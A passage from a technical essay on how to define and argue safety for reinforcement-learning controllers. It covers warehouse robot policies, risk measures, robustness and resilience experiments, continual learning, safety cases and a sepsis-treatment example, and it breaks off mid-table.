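The six conditions therefore exclude some rules, but they don't decide between A and B. The expected cost, the worst case and the mean of the worst trips all meet all six. If the cost is time in the zone, the expected cost favours B (0.8 seconds against 1.0) and the worst case favours A (1 second against 40). The mean of the worst trips depends on how many trips count as "worst". If they are a fraction $\alpha$ of all trips, and $\alpha$ is at least 2%, then

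$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(A) = 1, \qquad \text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(B) = \frac{0.8}{\alpha}$$

B is better only if $\alpha$ is above 80%. A test that counts four fifths of all trips as the worst ones is close to an ordinary average. Majumdar and Pavone say the agency's choice of rule will depend on its attitude to risk and may depend on the application. They suggest learning a rule from how people judge risk in that application. Such a rule would describe people's attitudes but wouldn't show that those attitudes are right.

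### What time in the zone leaves out

C is easier to rank by time in the zone. It spends none there, so it is no worse than A or B on any trip, and every rule that meets the monotonicity condition must rate it at least as safe as either. An engineer can find fault with C only by measuring something else.

One possible measure is whether the robot does its job, since a robot that never leaves its depot would pass every test of how long it spends in the zone. Tetteh and Fleming therefore look at the worst episodes and the reward together.

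Like C, the delivery vehicle in Imrie and colleagues' study often fails to finish. In the developers' tests, 60.2% of missions reached the destination and 7.56% ended in a collision. A test could otherwise end only when the energy ran out, so about 32% of missions must have left the vehicle stranded. The 60.2% success rate met the requirement of 60%. But somebody has to fetch a stranded vehicle, and Imrie and colleagues note that recovering a damaged one puts the operators at risk.

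C's blocked exits are a known problem with real robots. *In case of fire*, guidance from the mobile robot maker MiR, recommends that a site's contingency plan account for robots stopping in front of emergency exits, fire extinguishers and first aid equipment. American workplace rules are stricter. eCFR's *Maintenance, safeguards, and operational features for exit routes* requires exit routes to be "free and unobstructed" and prohibits placing equipment in them, even temporarily. A robot that stops in an exit route obstructs it even if nobody placed the robot there. The rule sets no acceptable probability of obstruction, so blocking an exit on even 1% of trips breaks it.

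A mobile robot's usual fail-safe response is to stop. Bragg and Habli describe a fail-safe state as one with limited functions that prevents or reduces harm. By that description, stopping puts the robot in a fail-safe state in an empty aisle but not in front of a fire exit.

The people responsible for the warehouse could remove this hazard without retraining the policy. Axelent, which sells safety fencing, recommends planning escape routes that vehicles cannot enter. C would then pass the exit test. Without such a change, Koopman and Widen's definition would reject all three policies if the constraints included both "never enter the zone" and "never block an exit".

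### Risk before and after somebody notices the exits

Suppose a robot in the zone injures one person for every million seconds it spends there. Over a million trips, A spends a million seconds in the zone and B spends 800,000. C blocks a fire exit 10,000 times, which causes two injuries if one blockage in 5,000 leads to an injury.

| Hazards in the analysis | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in the people-only zone | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
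| Robot in the zone or blocking an exit | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

*Injuries per million trips*

If society tolerates one injury per million trips, all three policies are safe according to the first analysis, and C is the safest. According to the second, only C is unsafe. The robot behaves the same way in both analyses, which differ in whether anyone doing them thought of the exits.

C's rank depends on the invented rate of one injury per 5,000 blockages. C is the worst policy if more than one blockage in 10,000 causes an injury, and the best if fewer than one in 12,500 does. One in 5,000 may well be too high. If each blockage lasts ten minutes and the warehouse has one emergency evacuation a year, only about one blockage in 53,000 coincides with an evacuation. This would happen 0.19 times per million trips, and C would be the worst policy only if each occurrence injured more than about five people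 on average. A blocked exit in a real fire could injure that many, but in a drill, or in a building with plenty of other exits, it probably wouldn't hurt anyone. As with the power grid, the ranking depends on how severe a rare event is.

The second analysis may also be incomplete. C needs 100,000 restarts per million trips, and each requires a person to go to the stopped machine. If one restart in 100,000 injured someone, C would cause as many injuries as A even if no exit were ever blocked.

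### Two readings of Safety-II

In the 2013 white paper, Hollnagel and colleagues define Safety-II as a single idea that combines coping with changing conditions and getting as many acceptable outcomes as possible. These two aims can favour different policies. Suppose staff sometimes close an aisle, and a trip succeeds if the robot delivers the goods without getting stuck or being helped by a person.

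| Successful deliveries | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aisles open | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| One aisle closed | 20% | 60% | 85% |
| All trips, with closures on 10% of them | 92.0% | 94.2% | 89.5% |

B has the most successes overall, but C copes best with varying conditions. A closure hardly affects C, while A nearly always fails when it can't take its usual route. A manager who wants as many things as possible to go right would choose B, and one who wants the robot to keep working whatever happens would choose C.

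The totals also depend on how often closures happen. If they affect a share $p$ of trips, the success rates in per cent are

$$A: 100 - 80p \qquad B: 98 - 38p \qquad C: 90 - 5p$$

A and B are equal at $p = 2/42$, about 5%, and B and C are equal at $p = 8/33$, about 24%. A leads when closures are rarer than 5%, B leads in between, and C leads when they are more common than 24%. A few months of building work could therefore change which policy counts as safest without any change to the policies.

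A's perfect score on routine trips also depends on what counts as acceptable. All those deliveries went through a zone that only people may enter. If that makes a delivery unacceptable, A's success rate on routine trips falls from 100% to zero, and its overall rate is at most 2%. B and C keep their scores on routine trips, because the trips on which B enters the zone already count as failures and C never enters it. The warehouse therefore has to decide whether brief entries are acceptable before it can count successes.

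### What more data would settle

Some of these disagreements come from missing facts, most importantly how injuries depend on what the robot does in the zone. The risk figures were calculated as if every second there were equally dangerous, which makes B slightly safer than A. But if people get hurt mainly because a robot appears where they don't expect one, the number of entries matters more than the number of seconds. A would then be fifty times as dangerous as B, because it enters the zone a million times per million trips and B enters 20,000 times. Or packers may get used to a robot that clips the corner on every trip and get hurt only when they try to push a stuck one out of the way, in which case B is the dangerous policy. Records of near misses could help to show which account is right, and so whether to set a limit on expected time, on entries or on each trip.

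Other facts are easier to collect. The engineers could use the warehouse's logs to find out how often aisles close. They would also have to measure how long each policy spends in the zone during a closure, since the existing figures cover only routine trips. Longer tests would help too, because B has about a 13% chance of completing 100 trips without getting stuck, and would then appear never to enter the zone. In Imrie and colleagues' case, the test results could include the number of missions that exceeded 20 steps as well as the average.

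The injury risk from blocked exits is harder to estimate. To be 95% confident that fewer than one blockage in 12,500 causes an injury, the engineers would need to observe about 37,500 blockages with no injuries, which would take 3.75 million trips. No responsible company would block fire exits to collect this data, so the engineers have to use records of fires and evacuations, and their estimate will stay rough.

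Even with perfect data, people could disagree about which policy to use. A and B put packers at risk, while C puts at risk everyone who might need the exit and whoever restarts the robot. Bragg and Habli would define "acceptably safe" by asking who the users and other stakeholders are and what they accept, aiming to share the risks and benefits fairly. The packers might reasonably object to A even if it had never hurt anyone, because the company had told them that robots would stay out. Even when the facts about injuries are known, it is partly a matter of attitude how much worse one long intrusion is than many short ones, and whether the rule about exits should hold however small the danger.

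A better design can make some of these choices unnecessary. If barriers kept the robot away from the exits and staff could restart it safely, C would fail only the test of resuming unaided, which most people would call an inconvenience in a robot that carries shoes.

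## Does adaptation make a learning system safer?

The three warehouse policies coped very differently with a closed aisle, but none of them learned from it. A robot that kept learning might have found a better route and delivered more goods, or it might have learned to cut through the packing area. Failure-centred and resilience-centred assurance differ most clearly on cases like this, because the first treats variation in a system's behaviour mainly as a threat and the second treats it mainly as a resource.

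### Variability as a threat or an asset

In *Variability*, Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019) argue against variation. They begin with nuts and bolts, which blacksmiths used to forge in matching pairs. In the nineteenth century Joseph Whitworth standardised screw threads so that parts from different makers would fit each other. Engineers limit variation in hardware with specifications, and organisations limit it in people with training, licences and procedures. Ale and colleagues worry about departures from the design even when those departures work. A mechanic who fits a non-standard part may get a machine running again, but nobody knows how fast the part will wear or how often to inspect it.

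Useful adjustments can also combine to cause an accident, as when two airliners collided on a runway at Tenerife in 1977. Airlines had diverted flights to a small airfield, some pilots had far more experience than their co-pilots, the controllers' English was limited, and visibility was poor. People in aviation regarded each of these as routine and as a sensible way to keep traffic moving. Ale and colleagues partly concede Hollnagel's point that such adjustments are usually why work succeeds. They note that work stops when workers protest by following every rule to the letter.

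Ale and colleagues object more strongly to counting recovery after a failure as a kind of safety. If a motorway bridge collapses, people can rebuild it, so society is resilient to bridge collapses. Society should still not accept a significant probability of a collapse, because the people on the bridge do not recover. They add that anyone who learns by trial, error and correction needs the error to happen first, and the error may be fatal. RL algorithms also learn this way.

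Hollnagel's definition avoids this objection because Safety-II counts only acceptable outcomes as successes. The objection still applies to measures of resilience that record only how quickly performance recovers, which several RL experiments use.

Ale and colleagues conclude that variability should be as low as possible, but for a controller this could refer to its actions or their outcomes. A robot that brakes earlier on ice varies its actions to keep its distance from people constant. If it always braked at the same point, it would stop in a different place on every surface. Reducing variation in a robot's actions can therefore increase variation in outcomes. Freezing a policy also doesn't stop its surroundings from changing. *Position* lists four ways in which they change after release: the policy's own actions alter them, conditions drift, people change what they want, and events occur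 that training never covered.

The dispute also conflates two kinds of adaptation. The robot that brakes earlier on ice may have a frozen policy that engineers tested before release, while one that changes its weights after sliding has a policy that nobody has tested. Most experiments on the resilience of RL controllers test frozen policies, so good results are not evidence that learning during use is safe.

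### A frozen policy on a power grid

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a frozen agent that relieves overloaded lines in a small simulated power grid. In a real control room, such an agent would recommend actions to a human dispatcher. They used three ways of corrupting the measurements that the agent received, without changing the grid itself.

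- Random disturbances imitated faulty instruments. At each five-minute step, with a probability between 20% and 100%, the program picked one measurement and either set it to zero or multiplied it by a random factor. Each error lasted half an hour on average.
- A gradient-based attacker changed the measurements at every step, by up to 10%, to make the agent's best action look less attractive.
- A learned attacker, which was itself trained by RL, chose when and how to strike. It could blank out or inflate a few measurements, or alter them by up to 10% to steer the agent towards a particular action.

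The researchers averaged the results over 35 episodes, each lasting up to 8,064 steps (four weeks). Survival is how long the grid ran before it failed, compared with how long it ran without disturbances.

| | Random | Gradient-based | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and total reward | Above 90%, except at the highest rate | Above 90% | Below 30% |
| Actions changed per 1,000 steps | 6 to 34 | 2 | 53 |
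| Drops in reward per 1,000 steps | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Steps for reward to recover | 393 to 527 | 467 | 518 |
| Steps for the grid's state to recover | 288 to 339 | 452 | 1,057 |

The agent therefore coped well with two kinds of disturbance and badly with the third. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, although it comes from one agent on one small grid. An engineer who had tested it only with random errors would have judged the agent robust.

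The recovery figures are harder to interpret. The learned attacker caused the fewest drops in reward, and reward took about as long to recover as under random errors, yet the grid failed much sooner. One likely reason for the low count is that a drop ending in a blackout counts only once, and no more drops can follow it. Only the last row clearly indicates a problem, since the grid took more than three and a half days to return to near its undisturbed state.

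Tjhay and colleagues also measure recovery time, from the lowest reward to the highest reward that follows it. That later peak may not be a return to normal, so they report the level reached separately. They leave open what scores an agent would need to be certified as safe, and propose setting those thresholds with grid operators.

### How robustness and resilience came apart

Robustness is keeping up performance while a disturbance lasts, and resilience is recovering from it. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the two have separate formulas for teams of RL agents that share a reward:

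$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \qquad J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s_u\Big]$$

Here $u$ is a disturbance and $s_u$ is a state that the disturbance has put the system in. To measure robustness, the researchers keep the disturbance going and add up the reward. To measure resilience, they start a new run from $s_u$ without the disturbance and add up the reward. They keep the policy fixed in both cases.

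They ran 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, drones, traffic and voltage control. These covered 18 tasks, 34 training configurations, five repetitions and 27 test conditions. One condition had no disturbances, and the other 26 were a robustness test and a resilience test for each of 13 disturbances. Six disturbances affected what the agents observed, six affected what they did, and one changed the environment.

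Under mild disturbances, the teams that performed best in ordinary conditions also tended to be the most robust and resilient. This link weakened as the disturbances grew more severe, and so did the link between robustness and resilience. Training for ordinary performance can therefore provide some robustness and resilience, but only against mild disturbances.

Two drone tasks show that a system can have robustness or resilience without the other. In the first, small errors in the drones' observations made them drift around their goals without settling, so they weren't robust. They were resilient, because they flew to their goals normally once the errors stopped. In the second, the drones were fairly robust to extra obstacles, which caused minor collisions but didn't stop them from reaching their goal. They recovered poorly, however. When the extra obstacles were removed and the drones started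 from the disturbed state, they were unusually close to the goal, accelerated too hard, overshot it and then struggled to hold their position.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to another. A team could withstand errors in its actions but fail when its observations were wrong, or withstand small errors in every agent but fail when one agent had a large error. These results are evidence against measuring resilience with a single score, and against expecting a policy trained on a list of known disturbances to cope with others.

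### The cost of recovering

A pass rate can conceal how hard a system had to work to succeed. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposes a recovery cost that adds up the extra effort between the moment a run departs from its normal course and the moment it returns:

$$C_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r} \frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau_t^{*}}\, g_t$$

The sum runs from the departure $t_d$ to the return $t_r$. $W$ is the work that would normally have remained at $t_d$, and $\Delta\tau_t/\tau_t^{*}$ compares the time taken at each step with the normal time. The factor $g_t$ measures how far three quantities exceed their usual levels: planning effort, physical effort, and a third that includes risk and lost progress.

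The study applied this measure to ten methods for controlling simulated household robots on 400 tasks. The methods use language models to plan the robots' actions, so the results are not direct evidence about RL policies, though the measure could be applied to them too. Among runs that succeeded, physical disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. Two methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed almost the same share of tasks (56.3% and 55.8%), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times CoPAL's.

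However, the method with the lowest recovery cost, 6.5, completed only 38.5% of its tasks. Improving one kind of resilience could also worsen another. A change meant to help the robots under severe stress raised the share of the task they completed from 83% to 92%, but nearly tripled their recovery cost. No method was best on every measure, so a buyer would have to decide which kind of resilience mattered.

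### Recovered reward and harm

Suppose delivery robots earn one point for each second of progress. One robot hits a pedestrian and is moving again after ten seconds. Another stops in time and waits five minutes for its operator. The first robot loses 10 points and the second loses 300, so the robot that hit somebody looks more resilient when resilience is measured by lost reward. A collision penalty would reverse the order only if it exceeded 290 points. The bridge argument applies here too, because the score measures the robot's recovery but not the pedestrian's.

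The published measures vary in how far they avoid this problem. Survival time on the power grid is close to a measure of harm, since it ends when the grid fails. In the drone task, the policy counted as fairly robust despite minor collisions. Some of the environmental disturbances used by Li and colleagues changed the scoring, such as the collision penalty and the permitted voltage range, so they partly measured sensitivity to the scoring rules.

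The household study does include violations of safety limits in its measure of how much stress a system can take. It compares five quantities with their thresholds and averages the $K$ worst ratios, and the system passes if the average is at least 1. With $K = 2$, a robot that fails on safety with a ratio of 0.8 but scores 1.3 on its next-worst quantity averages 1.05 and passes. The study also has a stricter version, which uses only the worst ratio and is the better choice when one of the quantities is harm to people.

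In all three studies, the experimenters also chose the disturbances. The tests show how controllers cope with faulty sensors, extra obstacles or altered instructions, but not with events the experimenters didn't include. The learned attacker on the power grid is a partial exception, because it found damaging combinations that no person had specified, though it worked within limits that people had set.

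### Policies that keep learning in use

The best commercial evidence for learning in use comes from two systems that *Position* describes. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers to passengers with an RL system that updated itself from the results. Drivers completed millions of extra rides a year, revenue rose by more than $30 million a year, and passengers waited less. Cursor, a coding tool, collected programmers' reactions to its suggestions and released a new version of its model about every two hours. It then made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted 28% more of them.

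These are large gains in changing conditions, but a poor match delays a passenger by only a few minutes, and a poor suggestion wastes a programmer's keystroke. Neither company had to consider what happens if the system injures someone while it learns. Lyft's engineers still wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they switched between the old and new systems to compare them before releasing the new one everywhere. Cursor's users always worked with a fixed version that was at most a few hours old.

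In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), simulated robots and one physical robot relearned stable behaviour after changes such as weakened motors. The researchers acknowledge that the unpredictable behaviour during relearning is usually unacceptable in real use, and they leave safety during adaptation as an open problem.

A robot far from its engineers also needs a way to score its own performance. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) addresses this by freezing the part of the network that predicts reward, while the robot keeps learning how its damaged body moves. The robot learns at a tenth of the original rate, to reduce forgetting, and adds a little random noise to its actions so that it experiences the effects of the damage. Freezing the reward predictor keeps the robot's goal stable,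 but leaves it no way to learn that a new situation is harmful.

### Losing earlier safe behaviour

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* tested simulated robots as they were damaged and repaired. A two-legged runner had to travel as far as possible while staying below about 3.2 metres per second. It lost or regained a leg every million steps over a run of eight million steps, and the researchers repeated each run five times.

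Some of the methods they compared use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to weights that mattered earlier. It adds a penalty to what training minimises:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value at the end of an earlier task, $F_i$ estimates how much the weight mattered for that task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A variant called Safe EWC also subtracts five points of reward for each unit of cost. In the table, forgetting is the reward lost on returning to a familiar condition, relative to the range of rewards.

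| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with no constraint | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

Protecting old weights did little for safety, because the robot had learned to run fast with those weights. CPO, which limits cost, kept the robot much slower but forgot the most. Safe EWC had the best combination of safety and retention, although its cost varied so much between runs that its lead over CPO is uncertain.

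The same study also trained a robot arm to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. Although the rule about the mug never changed, CPO's violations jumped when the task switched from the tap to the button, and again when it later returned to the button. Each time, CPO had to relearn how to avoid tipping the mug. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but succeeded at only 14% of its tasks, against 85% for CPO. Another method violated the rule least but succeeded at only 1%, so it has the same problem as the robot that is safe because it does nothing.

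These results show that a policy can lose safe behaviour while it adapts, even when the researchers tell it that the task has changed, as they did here. They do not show that freezing the policy would have been safer, because every method in the comparison kept learning, and a frozen policy trained on two legs might have done very badly on one. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, hints at when freezing is enough. When only the robot's mass or the friction changed, one policy could learn to handle every condition, so special methods that adapt without forgetting were unnecessary. The researchers removed legs to create a problem that one policy could not solve.

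### Limits on what a policy may unlearn

Some methods restrict learning so that the old safe behaviour survives. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, do this in three steps.

1. For every state in which some action is dangerous, they list the actions that are safe.
2. They compute a range for each weight of the trained policy, such that any policy with all its weights in range still picks a safe action in every listed state.
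3. They let the policy learn a new task, and after each update they move any weight that has left its range back to the edge.

In simple grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice, this kept the old task safe while the policy learned the new one. Policies that used EWC forgot some of their safe behaviour, since a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. Anisimov and colleagues also warn that a shield can hide such forgetting. The shield keeps blocking dangerous actions, so nobody notices that the policy now proposes more of them.

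The guarantee covers only the old task. If the holes in the ice have moved, a policy that is still safe on the old lake may lead the agent into a new hole. If an action that used to be dangerous is now the only safe one, the ranges can prevent the policy from learning it, unless the policy can tell the two lakes apart. The ranges also become harder to compute for larger networks, because the method's bounds get looser with each layer.

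Evidence from physical robots is more modest. Zhou and colleagues train a policy across varied simulated conditions, then penalise changes to its important weights as it adapts. In robot experiments, the method reduced forgetting and kept average costs under control, but these results cover only the conditions tested.

Another option is to judge in advance whether the system can adapt in time. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts how much adaptation a coming change will require and compares it with how much the system managed during calibration. If the change requires too much, the system tightens its constraints or hands control to a shield. This reduced violations early in adaptation, when they were most frequent, and made less difference later. The study doesn't fully report task performance, so some of the reduction may come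 from the system doing less. The method also depends on predicting the change, so it doesn't cover the surprises that Safety-II was meant for.

Learning can still cause harm when a system has a shield or monitor, because engineers tuned that safeguard to the policy and robot as they were before adaptation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that adaptation can leave a monitor miscalibrated or make a filter incompatible with the system it protects.

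### An experiment that could settle more of it

None of these studies compares the harm caused by a frozen version and a learning version of the same controller. An experiment to compare them might run as follows.

1. Engineers train one policy and make three copies. They freeze the first, let the second go on learning, and retrain the third away from the robot, testing each new version before they release it. All three have the same shield and the same human supervisor.
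2. Independent testers prepare a sequence of changes and announce none of them. It includes sudden damage, slow wear, a rare event that happens once, and a return to the original conditions.
3. Each copy goes through the same sequence many times in simulation, and then on physical robots that are too light and slow to hurt anyone.
4. The testers count harms and near misses from the moment of each change, including those that occur while a policy is learning. They report recovery time and completed tasks separately, so that neither can make up for a collision.

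If variability is mainly a threat, the learning copy should cause more harm just after each change and again when the old conditions return. If it is mainly a resource, the frozen copy should go on causing harm long after the learning copy has adjusted. Both could easily be true, and the result would then depend on how often conditions change. Suppose that after a change the frozen policy causes $h_F$ harms a week. The learning policy causes $h_E$ a week for the first $n$ weeks and $h_L$ a week after that, where $h_L$ is less than $h_F$. Learning causes less harm in total only if the next change is more than $T$ weeks away, where

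$$T = n\,\frac{h_E - h_L}{h_F - h_L}$$

Suppose the frozen policy causes 2 collisions a week, while the learning policy causes 10 a week for two weeks after each change in conditions and then 1 a week. Their totals are equal after $T = 18$ weeks. If conditions change every 13 weeks, the frozen policy causes 26 collisions between changes and the learning policy causes 31. If they change once a year, the frozen policy causes 104 and the learning policy 70. A frozen policy might therefore be better for a fleet in a city where the roadworks move every month, and a learning policy for a rover with a permanently damaged wheel.

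A difference of 104 collisions to 70 is unlikely to be due to chance. If collisions were ten times rarer, a year would produce about ten against seven, which could easily be due to chance, so the testers would need many more runs or would have to rely on near misses. The totals also don't show who gets hurt. The learning policy's extra collisions all happen in the first two weeks, to people who are nearby while it learns, and most of the benefit goes to people who meet it later.

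## Why a safety argument needs a definition first

Suppose a fleet's owner finds in the experiment that the frozen policy causes 104 collisions a year and the learning policy 70. The owner still has to decide whether either is safe enough to use. In many regulated industries that decision rests on a safety case, which opens with a claim that uses the word "safe" or a similar word. Whoever writes the case has to define that word before choosing what to test.

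### The diagram and its top claim

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which the shape of each box shows its job:

- A rectangle is a goal, meaning a claim that the case has to support.
- A parallelogram is a strategy, which explains how smaller claims support a larger one.
- A rounded rectangle is context, such as the definition of a term or the conditions under which a claim holds.
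- A circle is a solution, meaning a reference to evidence.
- A diamond marks a claim that nobody has developed yet.

In a safety argument for the gas canister, the top rectangle might read "The canister is safe to store", the context beside it might read "In a cool storeroom", and a circle at the bottom would refer to the burst tests.

Bragg and Habli propose a diagram for RL that starts with the goal that the RL system is acceptably safe. Its context boxes have to define "acceptably safe", "system" and "environment". Bragg and Habli single out the environment because it determines which rewards and costs the system receives. They then divide the goal into four claims, according to what the system is doing. In the examples, the heating controller keeps learning while in use.

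| Claim | What it might mean for the heating controller |
|---|---|
| The system is in a safe configuration | The present policy keeps the buffer tank within its permitted temperatures |
| It can reconfigure safely | What it learns from its rewards introduces no new hazardous behaviour |
| It can move safely to a fail-safe state | The rule-based controller takes over before the tank gets too hot or too cold |
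| The fail-safe state is safe | The rule-based controller can run the plant by itself |

The system should always be in one of these situations, each of which guarantees a minimum of safety even if the system has to do less. Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for all four claims to later work.

The argument also needs something or somebody to notice when the system has to move from one situation to the next. Accident counts come too late for this, so Bragg and Habli ask for leading indicators, which are warning signs that appear before any harm. The heating controller could use the tank's temperature. But engineers can't choose a warning sign until they have defined the unsafe state it should precede.

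### One claim developed in two ways

Suppose a delivery vehicle has made 400 test trips. Its engineers could define "acceptably safe" as spending an average of at most 20 steps per trip in damaging zones. Or they could define it by how well the vehicle recovers, requiring it to be back on its route within a minute, without hitting anything, after at least 95% of disturbances.

Suppose the trips averaged 16 steps in the zones, with a standard deviation of 40. The standard error is $40/\sqrt{400} = 2$ steps, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the true average is below about 19.3, which supports the first claim. Suppose also that something disturbed the vehicle on 12 of the trips and it recovered every time. Twelve recoveries in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, and the engineers would need about 60 in a row to support the second claim. The 400 trips are therefore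 enough to show that the vehicle is safe under the first definition, but far too few under the second.

Single observations change their meaning too.

| Observation | If safety is a cost limit | If safety is an ability to recover |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle strays into a zone and leaves after 15 steps | Adds 15 to the cost | A success, if it returned to its route in time |
| Testers switch off a camera | Counts only in proportion to how often cameras fail | Direct evidence |
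| The vehicle waits in its depot all day | A perfect result | No evidence, because nothing disturbed it |

The lower claims in Bragg and Habli's diagram also change. Under the cost limit, stopping inside a damaging zone is a bad fail-safe state because the cost rises with every step the vehicle stays there. Stopping anywhere else adds no cost, but under the second definition it is a failure unless the vehicle can start moving again, either by itself or with help from a person who counts as part of the system.

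### From hazards to requirements

AMLAS-RL, which Imrie and colleagues demonstrate on their simulated delivery vehicle, adapts an earlier method that was designed for supervised learning. Each of the six stages in AMLAS-RL produces part of the safety argument.

1. **Scoping.** The team turns hazards into safety requirements. For the vehicle, these were the 60% success rate, the limit of 20 steps in damaging zones, and a limit of 10% on missions that end in a collision.
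2. **Requirements.** Engineers restate these in terms that the policy's developers can use. Because this policy controls the whole vehicle, they changed nothing. For a policy that only steers, they would have to work out what steering contributes.
3. **Data.** A supervised learner needs a dataset here. RL generates its own experience, so the developers plan the training and their own tests. An independent team plans the verification, and the developers don't see that plan.
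4. **Learning.** The developers write the reward, record why they chose it, and train and test the policy.
5. **Verification.** The independent team runs its own tests, some of them deliberately hard. It also builds a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour and calculates probabilities from it.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers put the policy into the complete system and log the sequences of behaviour that go wrong.

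| Test | Trials | Reached destination | Average steps in zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, random starts | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Calculated from the model | 5,000 | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |
| Verifiers, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3. The policy passes on these averages if the context box for the environment specifies random starting positions, but fails if the box includes any place where somebody might leave the vehicle.

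The margins on the first requirement are too small to support either verdict. With 1,000 trials, the standard error of a success rate near 60% is about 1.5 percentage points, so 60.2% is weak evidence that the true rate exceeds 60%. With 250 trials, it is about 3 points, so 57.6% is weak evidence that the true rate is below 60%. If the true rate were 60.4%, the team would need roughly 40,000 trials to show that it exceeds 60%. Nobody had specified how confident the team had to be, although the definition needs that as much as it needs the 60% threshold.

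Translating a requirement into a formula can also introduce mistakes. The verifiers wrote two of their requirements as formulas for a program to check. The printed formulas swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle", so the first one requires a collision on at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably an error in the write-up, but a program given the wrong formula would not detect the error.

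AMLAS-RL assumes that the requirements from stage 1 are correct and leaves the wider safety case to justify them. The method starts from a definition of safety that has already been chosen.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) worry that authors who start from a claim will look for evidence that supports it. Their framework, SAFE-RL, therefore uses 17 questions, each of which requires evidence. They derive the questions from three goals (readiness for the real world, managing risk, and human control), which they divide into ten subgoals.

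Two of its authors and an outside expert applied it to their own projects. The paper describes all three as small drones, but the third involved ground vehicles. One question was whether the system can detect unfamiliar or hostile situations. The first drone project, on avoiding obstacles, measured how far each observation was from the training data and raised an alert beyond a threshold. The second, on batteries and routes, had no complete answer and assumed that the drone already carried a detector. The ground-vehicle project used an algorithm based on the system's dynamics to detect an adversary. Another question was whether a human overseer can see the critical factors. The answer was yes for both drone projects, based partly on planned displays, while the ground-vehicle project had no overseer.

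The questions usefully exposed a gap in the second project. But the study reports questionnaire answers from three people, all of whom had helped to refine the framework, and does not measure whether any vehicle became safer. The 17 questions cover both failure-centred matters, such as constraints, and resilience-centred ones, such as adapting to surprises, but they set no standard for how much of either is enough, so a team could answer them all without deciding what "safe" means for its drone.

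A newer method, *RL-STPA* (2026), adapts Leveson's hazard analysis and connects it more closely to tests. In its example, a drone learns a whole flight, including the landing. The analysts list hazards, such as failing to reach the target, and divide successful flights into three subtasks. They test the policy on each subtask with disturbances such as increasing wind, and record its success rate and how close the drone came to obstacles. The analysts can then trace a failure to a phase of the flight as well as to a hazard.

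### A case from intensive care

In a medical example, we can trace one hazard from the hospital ward to the training objective and back to a safety case. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but nobody has established the best doses. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, adapted an existing RL policy that picks one of five levels for each treatment. The policy learned from hospital records. Its reward was 15 points if the patient survived 90 days and minus 15 if the patient died, with smaller amounts during treatment based on organ failure and blood chemistry.

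Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers analysed how staff would use the policy. For vasopressors they found six hazards:

- giving none
- giving one unnecessarily
- giving the wrong drug
- giving the wrong dose
- giving it late
- changing the dose suddenly

The team analysed only the last hazard in full, a sudden change in the recommended dose. Such a change can make blood pressure fall or rise sharply, or disturb the heart's rhythm, and the most common of these drugs acts within minutes. The team traced the hazard to 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube to a badly chosen reward. From these causes, it derived the requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice".

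The team counted a change as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in one step. It then altered the training in two ways. It added the latest change in dose to the state, so that the policy could take the previous dose into account, and it added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\lambda \max\big(|\Delta v| - 0.75,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table combines patient counts with figures from an earlier paper on the same policies, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020).

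| | Doctors | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
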